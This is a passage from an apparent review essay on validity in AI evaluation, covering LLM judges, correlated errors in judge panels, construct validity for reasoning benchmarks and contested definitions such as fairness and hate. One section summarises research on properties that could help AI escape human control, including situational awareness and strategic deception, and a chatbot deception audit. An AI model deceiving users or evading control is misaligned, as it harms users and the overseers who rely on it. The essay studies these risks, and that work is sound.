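Training two small models on human-labelled texts made them more accurate under the original codebook, but also more likely to keep using the original labels when the definitions changed. Worked examples in the prompt also had a strong effect. When the definitions changed but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral scored at most 0.025 out of 1 for following the new definitions. When the examples matched the new definitions, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704. A team that revises a definition should therefore revise its examples at the same time, or the judge may keep applying the old version.

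*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar failure with rubrics. When researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion for 1,000 health conversations, the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's.

These are unusually hard tests. Someone told to call marches "rallies" might assume the codebook contained a mistake, whereas a team that narrows its definition of "demeaning" asks for a smaller change. The models Mishra and colleagues tested are also small or fairly old.

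Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. The three researchers also labelled the same texts, without discussing difficult cases. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most about texts that also divided the human labellers. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models, which suggests that these models were not ignoring the codebook.

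GPT-5.5 helped write most of the codebooks in that study and was one of the models that applied them, which may have made the codebooks easier for models to follow. But the main findings held with three codebooks from the original studies. So a current judge probably does respond to a definition, though a team can't assume it follows every clause.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that close agreement with people shows that a model is a reliable coder, but not that it measures the construct. A reliable coder gives the same labels as a person would, but it may do so by using a shortcut, a surface feature that usually accompanies the construct.

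For example, a judge might fail every reply that sounds confident and cites nothing. If most of the deceptive replies in a test looked like that, the judge's verdicts would match people's. But it would pass a chatbot that deceived in a hedged tone with invented citations.

Pita's main example is "authority", one of the few basic kinds of moral judgement in moral foundations theory. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each kind separately, it identified only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as authority. When another study asked it about all the kinds at once, it applied the authority label far too often, and fewer than one in five of those labels were right. In a third study, a model marked authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people after researchers added worked examples. Pita concludes that an instrument that overcounts or undercounts depending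 on the wording of the prompt isn't measuring authority.

This may be partly because authority is a difficult concept to code. The best human annotator scored only 0.67 out of 1 for matching the other coders on authority, compared with 0.87 for care, the kind of moral concern that models code best. But the best model scored 0.25 on authority, far below the best annotator's score.

Such errors can create false findings. Julian Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that sociologists had developed. For 10 of the codes, the errors varied with who was speaking. On low educational ambition, they were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, and 49% more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters. Errors of that size could reverse a relationship in the data and produce a pattern that isn't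 in the interviews. An audit that compares how a chatbot treats two groups could produce a false finding in the same way if its judge misreads one group's conversations more often.

A smaller model trained on the sociologists' labels had biased errors on only one code. Pita concludes from this that the difficulty of the task did not cause the language models' bias. But the smaller model had learned from the sociologists' own decisions and the language models had not, so incomplete instructions may have caused some of the bias.

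Neither case fully supports the claim about agreement. The models' labels for authority matched people's labels poorly, and the best model scored only 0.41 on the interviews, so both would have failed an ordinary check against human labels. A closer example is Thomas McCoy and colleagues' 2019 study of whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. The models had learned to predict that it did when the two sentences shared most of their words. On test cases where that rule gave the wrong answer, they scored below 10%, while people scored 97%. Those models are far weaker than current ones, but the method still works. A team can write cases in which the likely shortcut and the definition give different answers, then check which one the judge's answers match.

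Pita's own remedy, "grain calibration", tests each component of a construct separately. For care, the model answers three yes-or-no questions and quotes the words that justify each answer:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a being that can feel at stake, beyond a merely negative feeling?
- Does the writer take a moral stance towards the suffering?

"The patient broke two ribs" gets a yes on the first two questions and a no on the third, so it isn't an expression of care in this sense. "It was shameful to leave him there in pain" gets a yes on all three. The researcher then fits a rule that predicts human labels from the three answers and checks how much weight it gives each answer. If nearly all the weight falls on the first question, the labels may depend on words about suffering, and the researcher rewrites the questions and tries again.

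This would make a judge's mistakes much easier to trace. But Pita presents no original data, and the promised demonstration had not appeared when the paper came out. The model could also use a shortcut to answer each smaller question, and the words it quotes may not have determined its answer. Because the rule is fitted to human labels, it can reproduce the human coders' shortcuts too.

Dividing a concept this way also changes the effect of errors. Any one of ASSERT's criteria is enough to fail a transcript, so each new criterion adds false alarms. Each new component in Pita's definition of care adds missed cases, because all the components are necessary. If the model wrongly answered no to each question 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, a rule that required three yeses would miss about 14% of real expressions of care.

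### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so a team might instead ask several models to judge and trust them when they agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

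Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed on an item, they were wrong about 9% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel outperformed each of its members.

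Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that figure would be 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect from lowering the correlation between classifiers that read 15 open models' internal activity. Pairing different model families lowered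 the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose slightly with another.

A common explanation for these similarities is that models learn from much of the same text. This is plausible, but researchers haven't separated it from other causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge failed in the same places, but it could not separate the influence of training from overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters. The codebook may also be at fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Gemma used the same codebook to classify reports of political violence, and both did worst on the category "other".

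Adding judges can't fix a fault in the instructions they share. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) warns that a poor rubric can cause the same error in grading every answer, so that the grades are consistent but wrong. It recommends grading a sample over several runs, with each version of the rubric and with two judges. The team can then compare the variation due to runs, rubrics and judges with the real differences between answers.

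Most of this research used questions with accepted answers. When models give similar answers about a contested concept, those answers may reflect one defensible reading rather than a shared error, and a team that counts the models' votes could mistake that reading for the only defensible one.

### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

In the baseline deception audit, GPT-5.5 drafted the definition, served as the chatbot under test and judged the transcripts. Grok-4.3 wrote the scenarios and played the user. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for so many stages may lead to correlated errors across those stages.

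An omission can pass through the whole pipeline without anyone noticing. If the draft leaves out a form of deception and the editors don't add it, the scenario writer has no instruction to provoke it and the judge has no criterion for it. The chatbot could deceive people in that way constantly and still score 100%. A test built from the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric would miss identity erasure in the same way.

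*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) offers a rough way to estimate how much valid signal survives an evaluation by multiplying the shares preserved at each stage. If writing the tasks preserves 70%, simulating the user 80% and judging 75%, then 42% remains. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and thinks it is too optimistic when models from one company fill several roles and share biases. The percentages are also hard to obtain, and Caban could not estimate the one for judging in any of the five benchmark set-ups examined.

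Caban cites more concrete evidence on simulated users, from a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which the success rate of customer service agents varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real people in four countries. They made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Even if several judges agreed perfectly about such conversations, their judgments could still give a wrong picture of how the agent treats real customers.

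Human labels can correct some of these errors. Dell and Rambachan explain that a random sample checked by people can support sound estimates even when a model's labels are badly biased. If a judge passes 82% of all transcripts, and in a random sample people pass 5 percentage points fewer than the judge, the team can report about 77%, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. This correction can't account for conversations that the scenario writer never thought to create, so people also need to write some of the scenarios, preferably before they see the model's list.

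## Does the method extend from harms in text to capabilities?

Agarwal and colleagues name "reasoning" first among the contested concepts that evaluators need to define, but they tried their pipelines only on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Reasoning is harder to specify because it is a capability. An annotator can often tell that a sentence demeans a group by reading it, but to conclude that a model can reason, researchers have to examine its results on many tasks and rule out other ways it could have reached the answers.

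### What one answer can show

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a typical test question: what comes next in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13? A model that answers 21 may have inferred that each number is the sum of the two before it, or it may have memorised this famous sequence because it appeared thousands of times in training. Memorisation doesn't change whether a chatbot's output contains a slur, but it matters when testing reasoning because a memorised answer is no evidence of that capability.

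A team could write a concept spec for reasoning with a pattern such as "The text derives [CONCLUSION] from [PREMISES]", and annotators could probably apply it. But the labels would show only how often texts look like reasoning, and a fluent but mistaken proof would qualify. The format can't record how hard the question was, whether the model had seen it before, or how the model did on related questions.

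Reasoning also has several levels of sub-concepts, since it includes deduction, induction and planning, each of which covers many kinds of task. Agarwal and colleagues say another structure may work better for concepts with several levels. Some harms also show up only across many outputs, as with the love stories about heterosexual couples, but counting labels can reveal them. Even a perfect score on reasoning tasks doesn't show how the model achieved it.

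### What a specification for reasoning would need

Freiesleben argues that before writing any test questions, researchers should draw up a nomological network, which maps how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. In such a network, the meaning of "reasoning" depends on which tasks a good reasoner should do well and which other abilities should accompany reasoning.

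Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Under Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little help with working out what the construct is.

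Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a unique place in such a network. Freiesleben replies that this may be a problem with psychologists' networks, which are sparse because they can't get the same people to take hundreds of tests. Researchers can easily give a language model that many.

A specification for reasoning might contain at least these four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
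| Task domain | Deduction, induction and planning problems in text, without software tools |
| Difficulty | Problems that need from 2 to 20 steps, with results reported for each level |
| Rival explanations | Memorisation, checked with newly written problems; guessing, checked with open questions; shortcuts, checked with problems where the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
| Expected relations | Strong correlation with other reasoning tests, including those in a different format, and weaker correlation with tests of factual recall |

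Difficulty and guessing need separate entries because they affect scores differently. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a standard formula from educational testing for the chance of a correct answer:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with five options, c is 0.2. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% chance of answering correctly. Without options to guess from, the same model would have a 50% chance.

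The expected relations are the most disputed part, because they have to come from some theory. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben admits that language models may not share this structure, but argues that people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person.

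Kearns considers it misguided to impose a human theory on language models. Unlike people, models can train on leaked test questions, and their parameter counts help predict their scores. Kearns also cites a 2024 attempt by Ilić and Gignac to sort leaderboard results from 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They couldn't get an acceptable fit and ended up with a general factor that affected every test. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the theory, because Ilić and Gignac had to assign existing tests to abilities the tests may not have been designed to measure.

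### Checking the construct against scores

A language model could draft all four parts of the table, but the expected relations are predictions that only scores can confirm. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 17 existing capability benchmarks and 39 existing safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. If the groups are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less.

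The second prediction often failed for capabilities, because rankings often correlated as strongly between benchmarks for different capabilities as between benchmarks for the same one. The first prediction often failed for safety, because benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

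The test also showed that BBQ-accuracy is misleading as a measure of bias. It counts correct answers on a test for social bias, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. A company could therefore improve its "bias" score by training its model to reason better. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

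Other researchers have found the same overlap among capabilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten common benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Kearns used 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks ranging from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm, with results from 4,395 models. The standard method for such data assumes that

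x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L records how much each score depends on each ability, and e is error. With this method, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. A revised method included size and modelled scores as rising along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But the S-shaped curve alone produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so accounting for size probably wasn't what broke up the dominant factor. The revised method also predicted scores on new tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.156 compared with 1.473), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

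A team could define reasoning and knowledge clearly and still find that its two tests rank every model in the same order. The concepts could still be distinct, because developers may improve both abilities at once. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory also predicts that abilities correlate, so a useful specification has to state how strong a correlation would count against treating them as separate. Until researchers find models that are strong in one ability and weak in the other, the scores don't justify reporting two separate results.

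The statistics can't replace the definition either. Desai and colleagues point out that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may mean that one is invalid, or that they measure different but legitimate kinds of reasoning. Their groups were broad because benchmark makers often describe their targets vaguely. Kearns could name the factors only after looking at the tasks and judging, for instance, that one involved several steps of reasoning and keeping track of changes.

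### Telling a capability from its near relations

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They had to decide which rival explanations matter for particular capabilities. To get the top mark for construct validity, a study had to define its property with clear boundaries and distinguish it from similar ones, for example strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also had to test or address rival explanations such as memorisation, superficial pattern matching and simple obedience to the prompt.

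Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, shows why these criteria are needed. A model that correctly says it is being tested may have worked this out from clues in the conversation, or it may remember the question from a public benchmark. Scores on one situational awareness dataset correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge test, which raises doubts about whether the dataset measures a separate ability.

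Three of the six assessments of situational awareness counted in favour of it and three against. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness "weakly implausible" in the systems available up to mid-2025. They found that a stricter rater could have reached "highly implausible" and a more generous one "weakly plausible".

Even with detailed criteria, the three raters were unanimous on only 60% of 75 scores. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.24, partly because they gave the middle mark so often, and a measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. But when they assessed how well one study had measured strategic deception, each chose a different mark. Language models listed possible problems with each study, and people did all the scoring. A team could divide the work on a capability specification in the same way, though Uuk and colleagues did not measure how good the models' suggestions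 were.

### Having models build the tests

No one appears to have tested whether a language model can write a full specification for a capability. In the nearest experiments, models write the tasks. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an expensive benchmark and asked them to build a cheaper substitute that would rank models the same way. The reference benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

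Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to score the answers. It could see how seven models had performed on the reference benchmark and try its tasks on those models. Zhu and colleagues kept three other models hidden until the end, then collected new answers from all ten. The table shows how often each substitute benchmark ranked a pair of models in the same order as the reference. Random ordering would match the reference about 50% of the time.

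| Agent that built the substitute | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with a hidden model | SWE-bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, pairs with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% |

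Five of the ten substitutes did worse than random ordering, partly because ties counted as errors. Six shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among those the agent could check while building it, but only 13.6% of those with a hidden model. With only ten models and one reported result per agent on each benchmark, these figures are too noisy to rank the agents, but they support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the substitutes are far from reliable.

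Even with a better agent, people would still have to decide which rankings to treat as correct. Zhu and colleagues used the rankings from reference benchmarks they chose, so a perfect substitute for SWE-bench would reproduce any faults in its ranking. An agent could also match the ranking without testing the right ability. For example, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its scoring signals and kept the one that best fitted the known results. Because capability benchmarks correlate strongly, even a set of general knowledge questions might reproduce part of a coding ranking.

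*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gave a model much more freedom. This "scientist" model invents a family of tasks, names the capability they measure and writes the scoring code. It discards ideas too similar to earlier ones, then tests another model, or itself, on the rest. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about $0.10 per task.

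Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with people's judgements (0.86 out of 1), though less well on the hardest tasks. Neither result shows that tasks with the same capability label measure one ability. Showing that would require the kind of correlations that Desai and colleagues calculated.

One reported failure shows how easily a rival explanation can go unnoticed. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer.

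The map of capabilities also depended on which model generated the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including more abstract and interdisciplinary ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably write better tasks. But Lu and colleagues asked the scientist for interesting new tasks, not for a test of any particular capability, and they recommend using the method alongside existing tests. A school that wanted to know whether a model reasons well enough to tutor algebra would still have to decide what kind of reasoning a tutor needs and which of the tasks matter.

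## Can a pipeline settle which definition to use?

One school might want an algebra tutor that can prove its answers, and another might want one that can find the mistake in a pupil's working. Both could call what they want "good reasoning" without misusing the term. A pipeline could write a definition for either school, but whether it could also settle which definition to use depends on why people disagree about the concept.

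### Disputes that argument doesn't end

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argues that the proper use of some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, "inevitably involves endless disputes". In his example, two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera can examine the paint, because they agree on what the words mean, but examining it won't help if they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art. In the second kind of dispute, each side can have good evidence and arguments, but no argument will persuade everyone.

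Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The title goes to the team that plays best, not the one that scores most, and there are no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions. The team with the largest and loudest following holds the title for the moment, but the other teams' supporters don't concede that it plays best.

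Gallie lists seven conditions for such a concept and applies them to democracy.

| Condition | How democracy meets it |
|---|---|
| The concept expresses approval of an achievement | Calling a policy democratic is usually praise |
| The achievement has several parts | They include elections, equal access to office and active participation |
| People can rank the parts differently | Some put the power to remove a government first, others participation |
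| The achievement can change with circumstances | People raise or lower their democratic targets as conditions alter |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | People defend their own use and attack rival ones |
| All sides look back to a shared model | They claim a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
| Competition between uses plausibly improves the achievement | Gallie leaves this open, since rivalry might only inflame conflict |

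The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use the same word for unrelated things and could simply use a different word for each.

"Fairness" fits most of the list. "Harm" and "hate" fit less well, because they express disapproval and have no obvious founding tradition. Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, review five decades of debate about Gallie's account and loosen it on both points. They allow for negative concepts and adopt Steven Lukes's suggestion that several clear cases can take the place of a single model. A call to murder the members of an ethnic group is a clear case of hate, so a team can reject any definition that excludes it, even if the rest of the dispute stays open.

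The main criticism of Gallie is that his account leads to relativism. According to Collier and colleagues, the philosopher John Gray thought it would end in self-defeating scepticism, and Barry Clarke objected that it would make any eccentric use of a word as valid as any other. Gallie replies with the example of a wavering supporter of the direction team who watches a brilliant display of fast bowling, sees more clearly what speed contributes to a game they already value, and changes sides. Committed supporters of other teams are impressed but do not change sides. The display is a good reason for both reactions, so an argument can have force without converting everyone. Mason (2009), in *The notion of an essentially contested concept*, moves further from relativism. On his reading, people can reasonably disagree about such a concept even if one interpretation is correct and the others are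 mistaken.

Collier and colleagues think the worry about relativism is fair when the aim is to establish one unambiguous meaning, but misplaced when it is to describe how people use complex concepts. An evaluation team has to fix a meaning, so it can't ignore the worry. But it can settle for what Norman Care, another of Gallie's commentators, called practical closure, in which people agree on a meaning for a time so that they can act. That is enough for a benchmark, as long as its makers don't present their temporary choice as settling the debate.

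### Unclear words, different settings and different values

Many disputes about definitions are easier to resolve than the ones Gallie had in mind. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Suppose two of its managers disagree about whether the tool is fair.

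Two people who disagree about a hiring tool may simply be unclear about what they are judging. If one means the tool's ranking and the other means the final hires, a sentence in the definition will clear up the disagreement.

They may instead have different settings in mind, one thinking of controllers, whose mistakes can endanger passengers, and the other of apprentices, who will be trained after they arrive. Each might accept the other's definition for the job the other has in mind. Political scientists also adjust definitions to the setting. By late twentieth-century standards, late nineteenth-century Europe had no democracies, partly because so few people could vote. Collier and colleagues describe how scholars who compare the two periods therefore judge each country by the norms of its own time.

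Or the managers may agree on the wording and the job but hold different values. One thinks a fair process puts the best-qualified applicants first, and the other thinks it should also widen opportunity in regions with few jobs. Gallie finds a similar split in social justice, between rewarding merit and securing a decent life for everyone who cooperates. A more detailed definition would make this disagreement easier to see but wouldn't resolve it.

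A team can find out which kind of dispute it has by clarifying the wording, then naming the exact job and decision, and checking after each step whether people still disagree. It should also check the facts, since the managers might stop arguing if they learned that recruiters ignore the ranking.

A language model can help by spotting a term with two readings, asking which job someone has in mind, and setting out the strongest case for each view of fairness. If the managers still disagree, someone has to choose a definition.

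### The case against full automation

Agarwal and colleagues say that human judgement remains essential, but they don't give a detailed argument for keeping the choice of definition in human hands. One such argument has four premises:

1. A contested concept has several defensible definitions.
2. Choosing one of them favours some people's interests over others'.
3. A choice of that kind needs someone who is answerable for it.
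4. A model's output does not supply such a person.

If all four are true, a pipeline's output can't settle the definition on its own.

The first premise holds even if Mason is right that one interpretation may be correct, as long as reasonable people can't agree on which one. But it doesn't hold for every disputed word. The political theorist David Beetham thought scholars had greatly exaggerated their disagreements about democracy, and the same may be true of some concepts in AI evaluation. Some disputes also disappear when a team stops combining several properties under one name. A company could report invented sources and misleading omissions separately, without calculating a rate for "deception". But someone would still have to decide which properties to report, and readers might add them up anyway.

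The second premise is clearest in politics. Augusto Pinochet called his military regime in Chile a "protected democracy", while his opponents called it a dictatorship. After he left power, critics used his phrase to complain that the army still had too much influence. Collier and colleagues use the episode to show that opponents understood each other's use of the word, but it also shows how much each side stood to gain from a definition. Definitions in AI evaluation can have similar effects. Wallach and colleagues observe that any measurement of an abstract concept includes some of its meanings and leaves out others. If a company's definition of deception left out misleading omissions, its chatbot would look more honest, and the results would not include users misled that way. Other choices, such as whether to list vermin separately from other animals, affect hardly anyone. A team can leave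 many of those to a model, although people may disagree about which choices are minor.

Research teams seem to be a counterexample to the third premise. Nobody elected the 12 researchers who defined erasure, and the researchers who later took that definition to members of the public kept the final say. If researchers may choose a definition without a mandate, it is hard to see why a model may not.

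The best reply is that being answerable doesn't require a mandate. Critics can ask named researchers for their reasons, and the researchers can admit a mistake, publish a correction and lose some of their reputation. If a company uses their definition to decide whether to release a product, the company becomes answerable too. A model can also defend a definition on request, but it can usually be prompted to defend the rival definition as well, and it can't commit a company to changing a test or compensating anyone. By this standard, researchers who publish a definition and never respond to criticism are not answerable in any useful sense either.

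The fourth premise is true of the output alone, but a person can adopt that output and take responsibility for it. The argument therefore rules out only machine-written definitions that nobody adopts. Fogliato and colleagues point out that editing a model's draft moves the freedom to choose into the edited specification rather than removing it. The editors should therefore be able to explain what they kept as well as what they changed. The danger is that someone approves 116 slot values without reading most of them, and is then responsible in name for a definition they can't defend.

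Agarwal and colleagues reply on practical grounds that teams without AI help often write no definition at all, so annotators make the choice one label at a time and nobody is responsible for the result. A published machine draft is better, since critics can see what to object to. This is a good reason to use pipelines for drafting, but not a reason to accept the draft unexamined. A missing definition also has a small advantage over a bad one, because readers can see that the question is still open.

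### How agreement can hide a dispute

The simulated panel on hate-based rhetoric included a First Amendment scholar, whose persona description lists limits based on civil liberties and "overbreadth", the legal objection that a rule forbids too much speech. A real scholar with those interests might well have objected when the panel counted hostile policy proposals as hate, since that category could include ordinary arguments for stricter immigration law.

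The shortened log that Agarwal and colleagues published contains no such objection. Every expert contribution in it adds something to the concept, and no expert argues for leaving something out. In the third round, the experts "converge". The full log may record more disagreement, but the moderator's job was to produce one list. The finished spec includes legal and bureaucratic exclusion as a form of hate and doesn't mention that anyone might dispute this classification.

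A company that uses the spec could report political arguments as hate without knowing it had taken a side. *Contested essential concepts in international relations* (Berenskötter and Guzzini, 2025) argues that debate over the meaning of a central concept has analytical, normative and political value. A pipeline that discards the debate loses that value, even if its final definition is good.

The pipeline could instruct the moderator to report disagreements as well as agreements, and assign at least one persona to argue for a narrower concept. It could also note who might reject each slot value and why. Without such instructions, personas running on the same model may not disagree much, and even with them, their objections might miss what real opponents would say.

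### Several definitions, a record of rejected ones, or a local decision

A team that knows its concept is disputed could publish several specs and report results under each. If one chatbot demeans people less than another under every serious definition, a buyer can choose it without settling what "demeaning" means. If the ranking changes with the definition, the buyer learns that the choice depends on values. Pipelines make this much easier because an extra draft takes little work, though each one still needs checking. The drawbacks are that someone has to decide which definitions are serious, that a company can advertise the most flattering result, and that a rule such as "release at 90%" needs a single number.

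Recording the rejected definitions takes less work. In the deception audit, readers can challenge both of Fogliato and colleagues' reasons for rejecting narrower definitions. They left out intent based on what a transcript can show, but they counted more than plainly false statements based on a judgement about what matters. However, someone who thinks a chatbot should never tell even a trivial lie would want a broader definition, and the record doesn't include one. The record also doesn't change the headline figure, so people who read only the figure won't know about the dispute.

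Holmes and colleagues propose a third approach, called context specification, in which an organisation defines its concepts for one deployment with the people involved. These should include people who decide whether to adopt the system, people who will use it or be accountable for it, and people who stand to gain or lose from the evaluation criteria. A team collects their concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents, groups the concerns into named constructs, and works out what evidence each construct needs. The main product is a "Context Brief", which also records constraints, upcoming decisions and open questions.

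In the rail example, a worry that the tool creates extra work becomes a question about productivity, and a worry that staff will lose their skills becomes one about over-reliance. The team then describes how the harm might come about. Recruiters under time pressure might trust whoever is at the top of the list, or read the chatbot's summary first and let it influence how they read the application. The brief therefore includes questions about how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records it. Testing the chatbot's answers alone could not show this, so the operator would have to observe recruiters at work.

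Holmes and colleagues give language models a supporting role. Models can summarise policies and logs, suggest topics before people meet, and serve as a "lightweight elicitation tool" when access to people is limited. But informal workarounds and incentives rarely appear in documents, so the team usually has to ask people about them directly.

This approach works well when settings differ, since the operator can define over-reliance for its own recruiters without deciding what it means in a hospital. It helps less when people in one setting have different values. Holmes and colleagues want constructs to be neutral as well as precise, but no wording of "fair" will be neutral between the manager who cares only about merit and the one who also wants to widen opportunity, and they give no rule for deciding between the two. Their example lists applicants among the people affected, but its interviews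 and trial involve only staff and managers. An operator that copied it could end up with a definition of fairness that no applicant had discussed.

The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real organisations. They warn that many organisations lack the skills and up-to-date documents the process needs, and that internal politics can limit what people will say. Local definitions also make comparison harder. A regulator who wanted to compare hiring tools across 50 employers would need some shared criteria, which the employers could supplement with their own.

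### Changing the definition on purpose

A team can also measure how much a dispute matters. The sensitivity tests in the deception audit always kept the same definition. Fogliato and colleagues borrowed the approach from multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a study under many reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. They find the results easiest to interpret when the definition is fixed, because a new definition changes the quantity being measured as well as the estimate of it. Fixing the definition is sensible for testing instruments, but it leaves out the choice people are most likely to argue about, which is the definition itself.

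The team could vary the definition while keeping the same 120 transcripts and the same judge. It would write one rubric for the original definition, a narrower one that counts only plainly false statements, and a broader one that also counts trivial falsehoods. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 transcripts (82%) pass under the original definition, 107 (89%) under the narrow one and 86 (72%) under the broad one. Rereading the real transcripts under one definition hardly changed the rate, so a spread of 17 points would mostly reflect the definitions. Averaging the three rates would make no sense, because each measures something different.

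The direction of the change is partly predictable. Because a single violation fails a transcript, removing criteria can only turn failures into passes, as long as the judge's other verdicts stay the same and some criterion still applies to every transcript. It would be more useful to check whether the ranking of chatbots changes. With three definitions, three judges and three chatbots, the team would have 27 rates to compare. If one chatbot came first in all nine combinations of definition and judge, its lead would not depend on which of those definitions or judges the team used.

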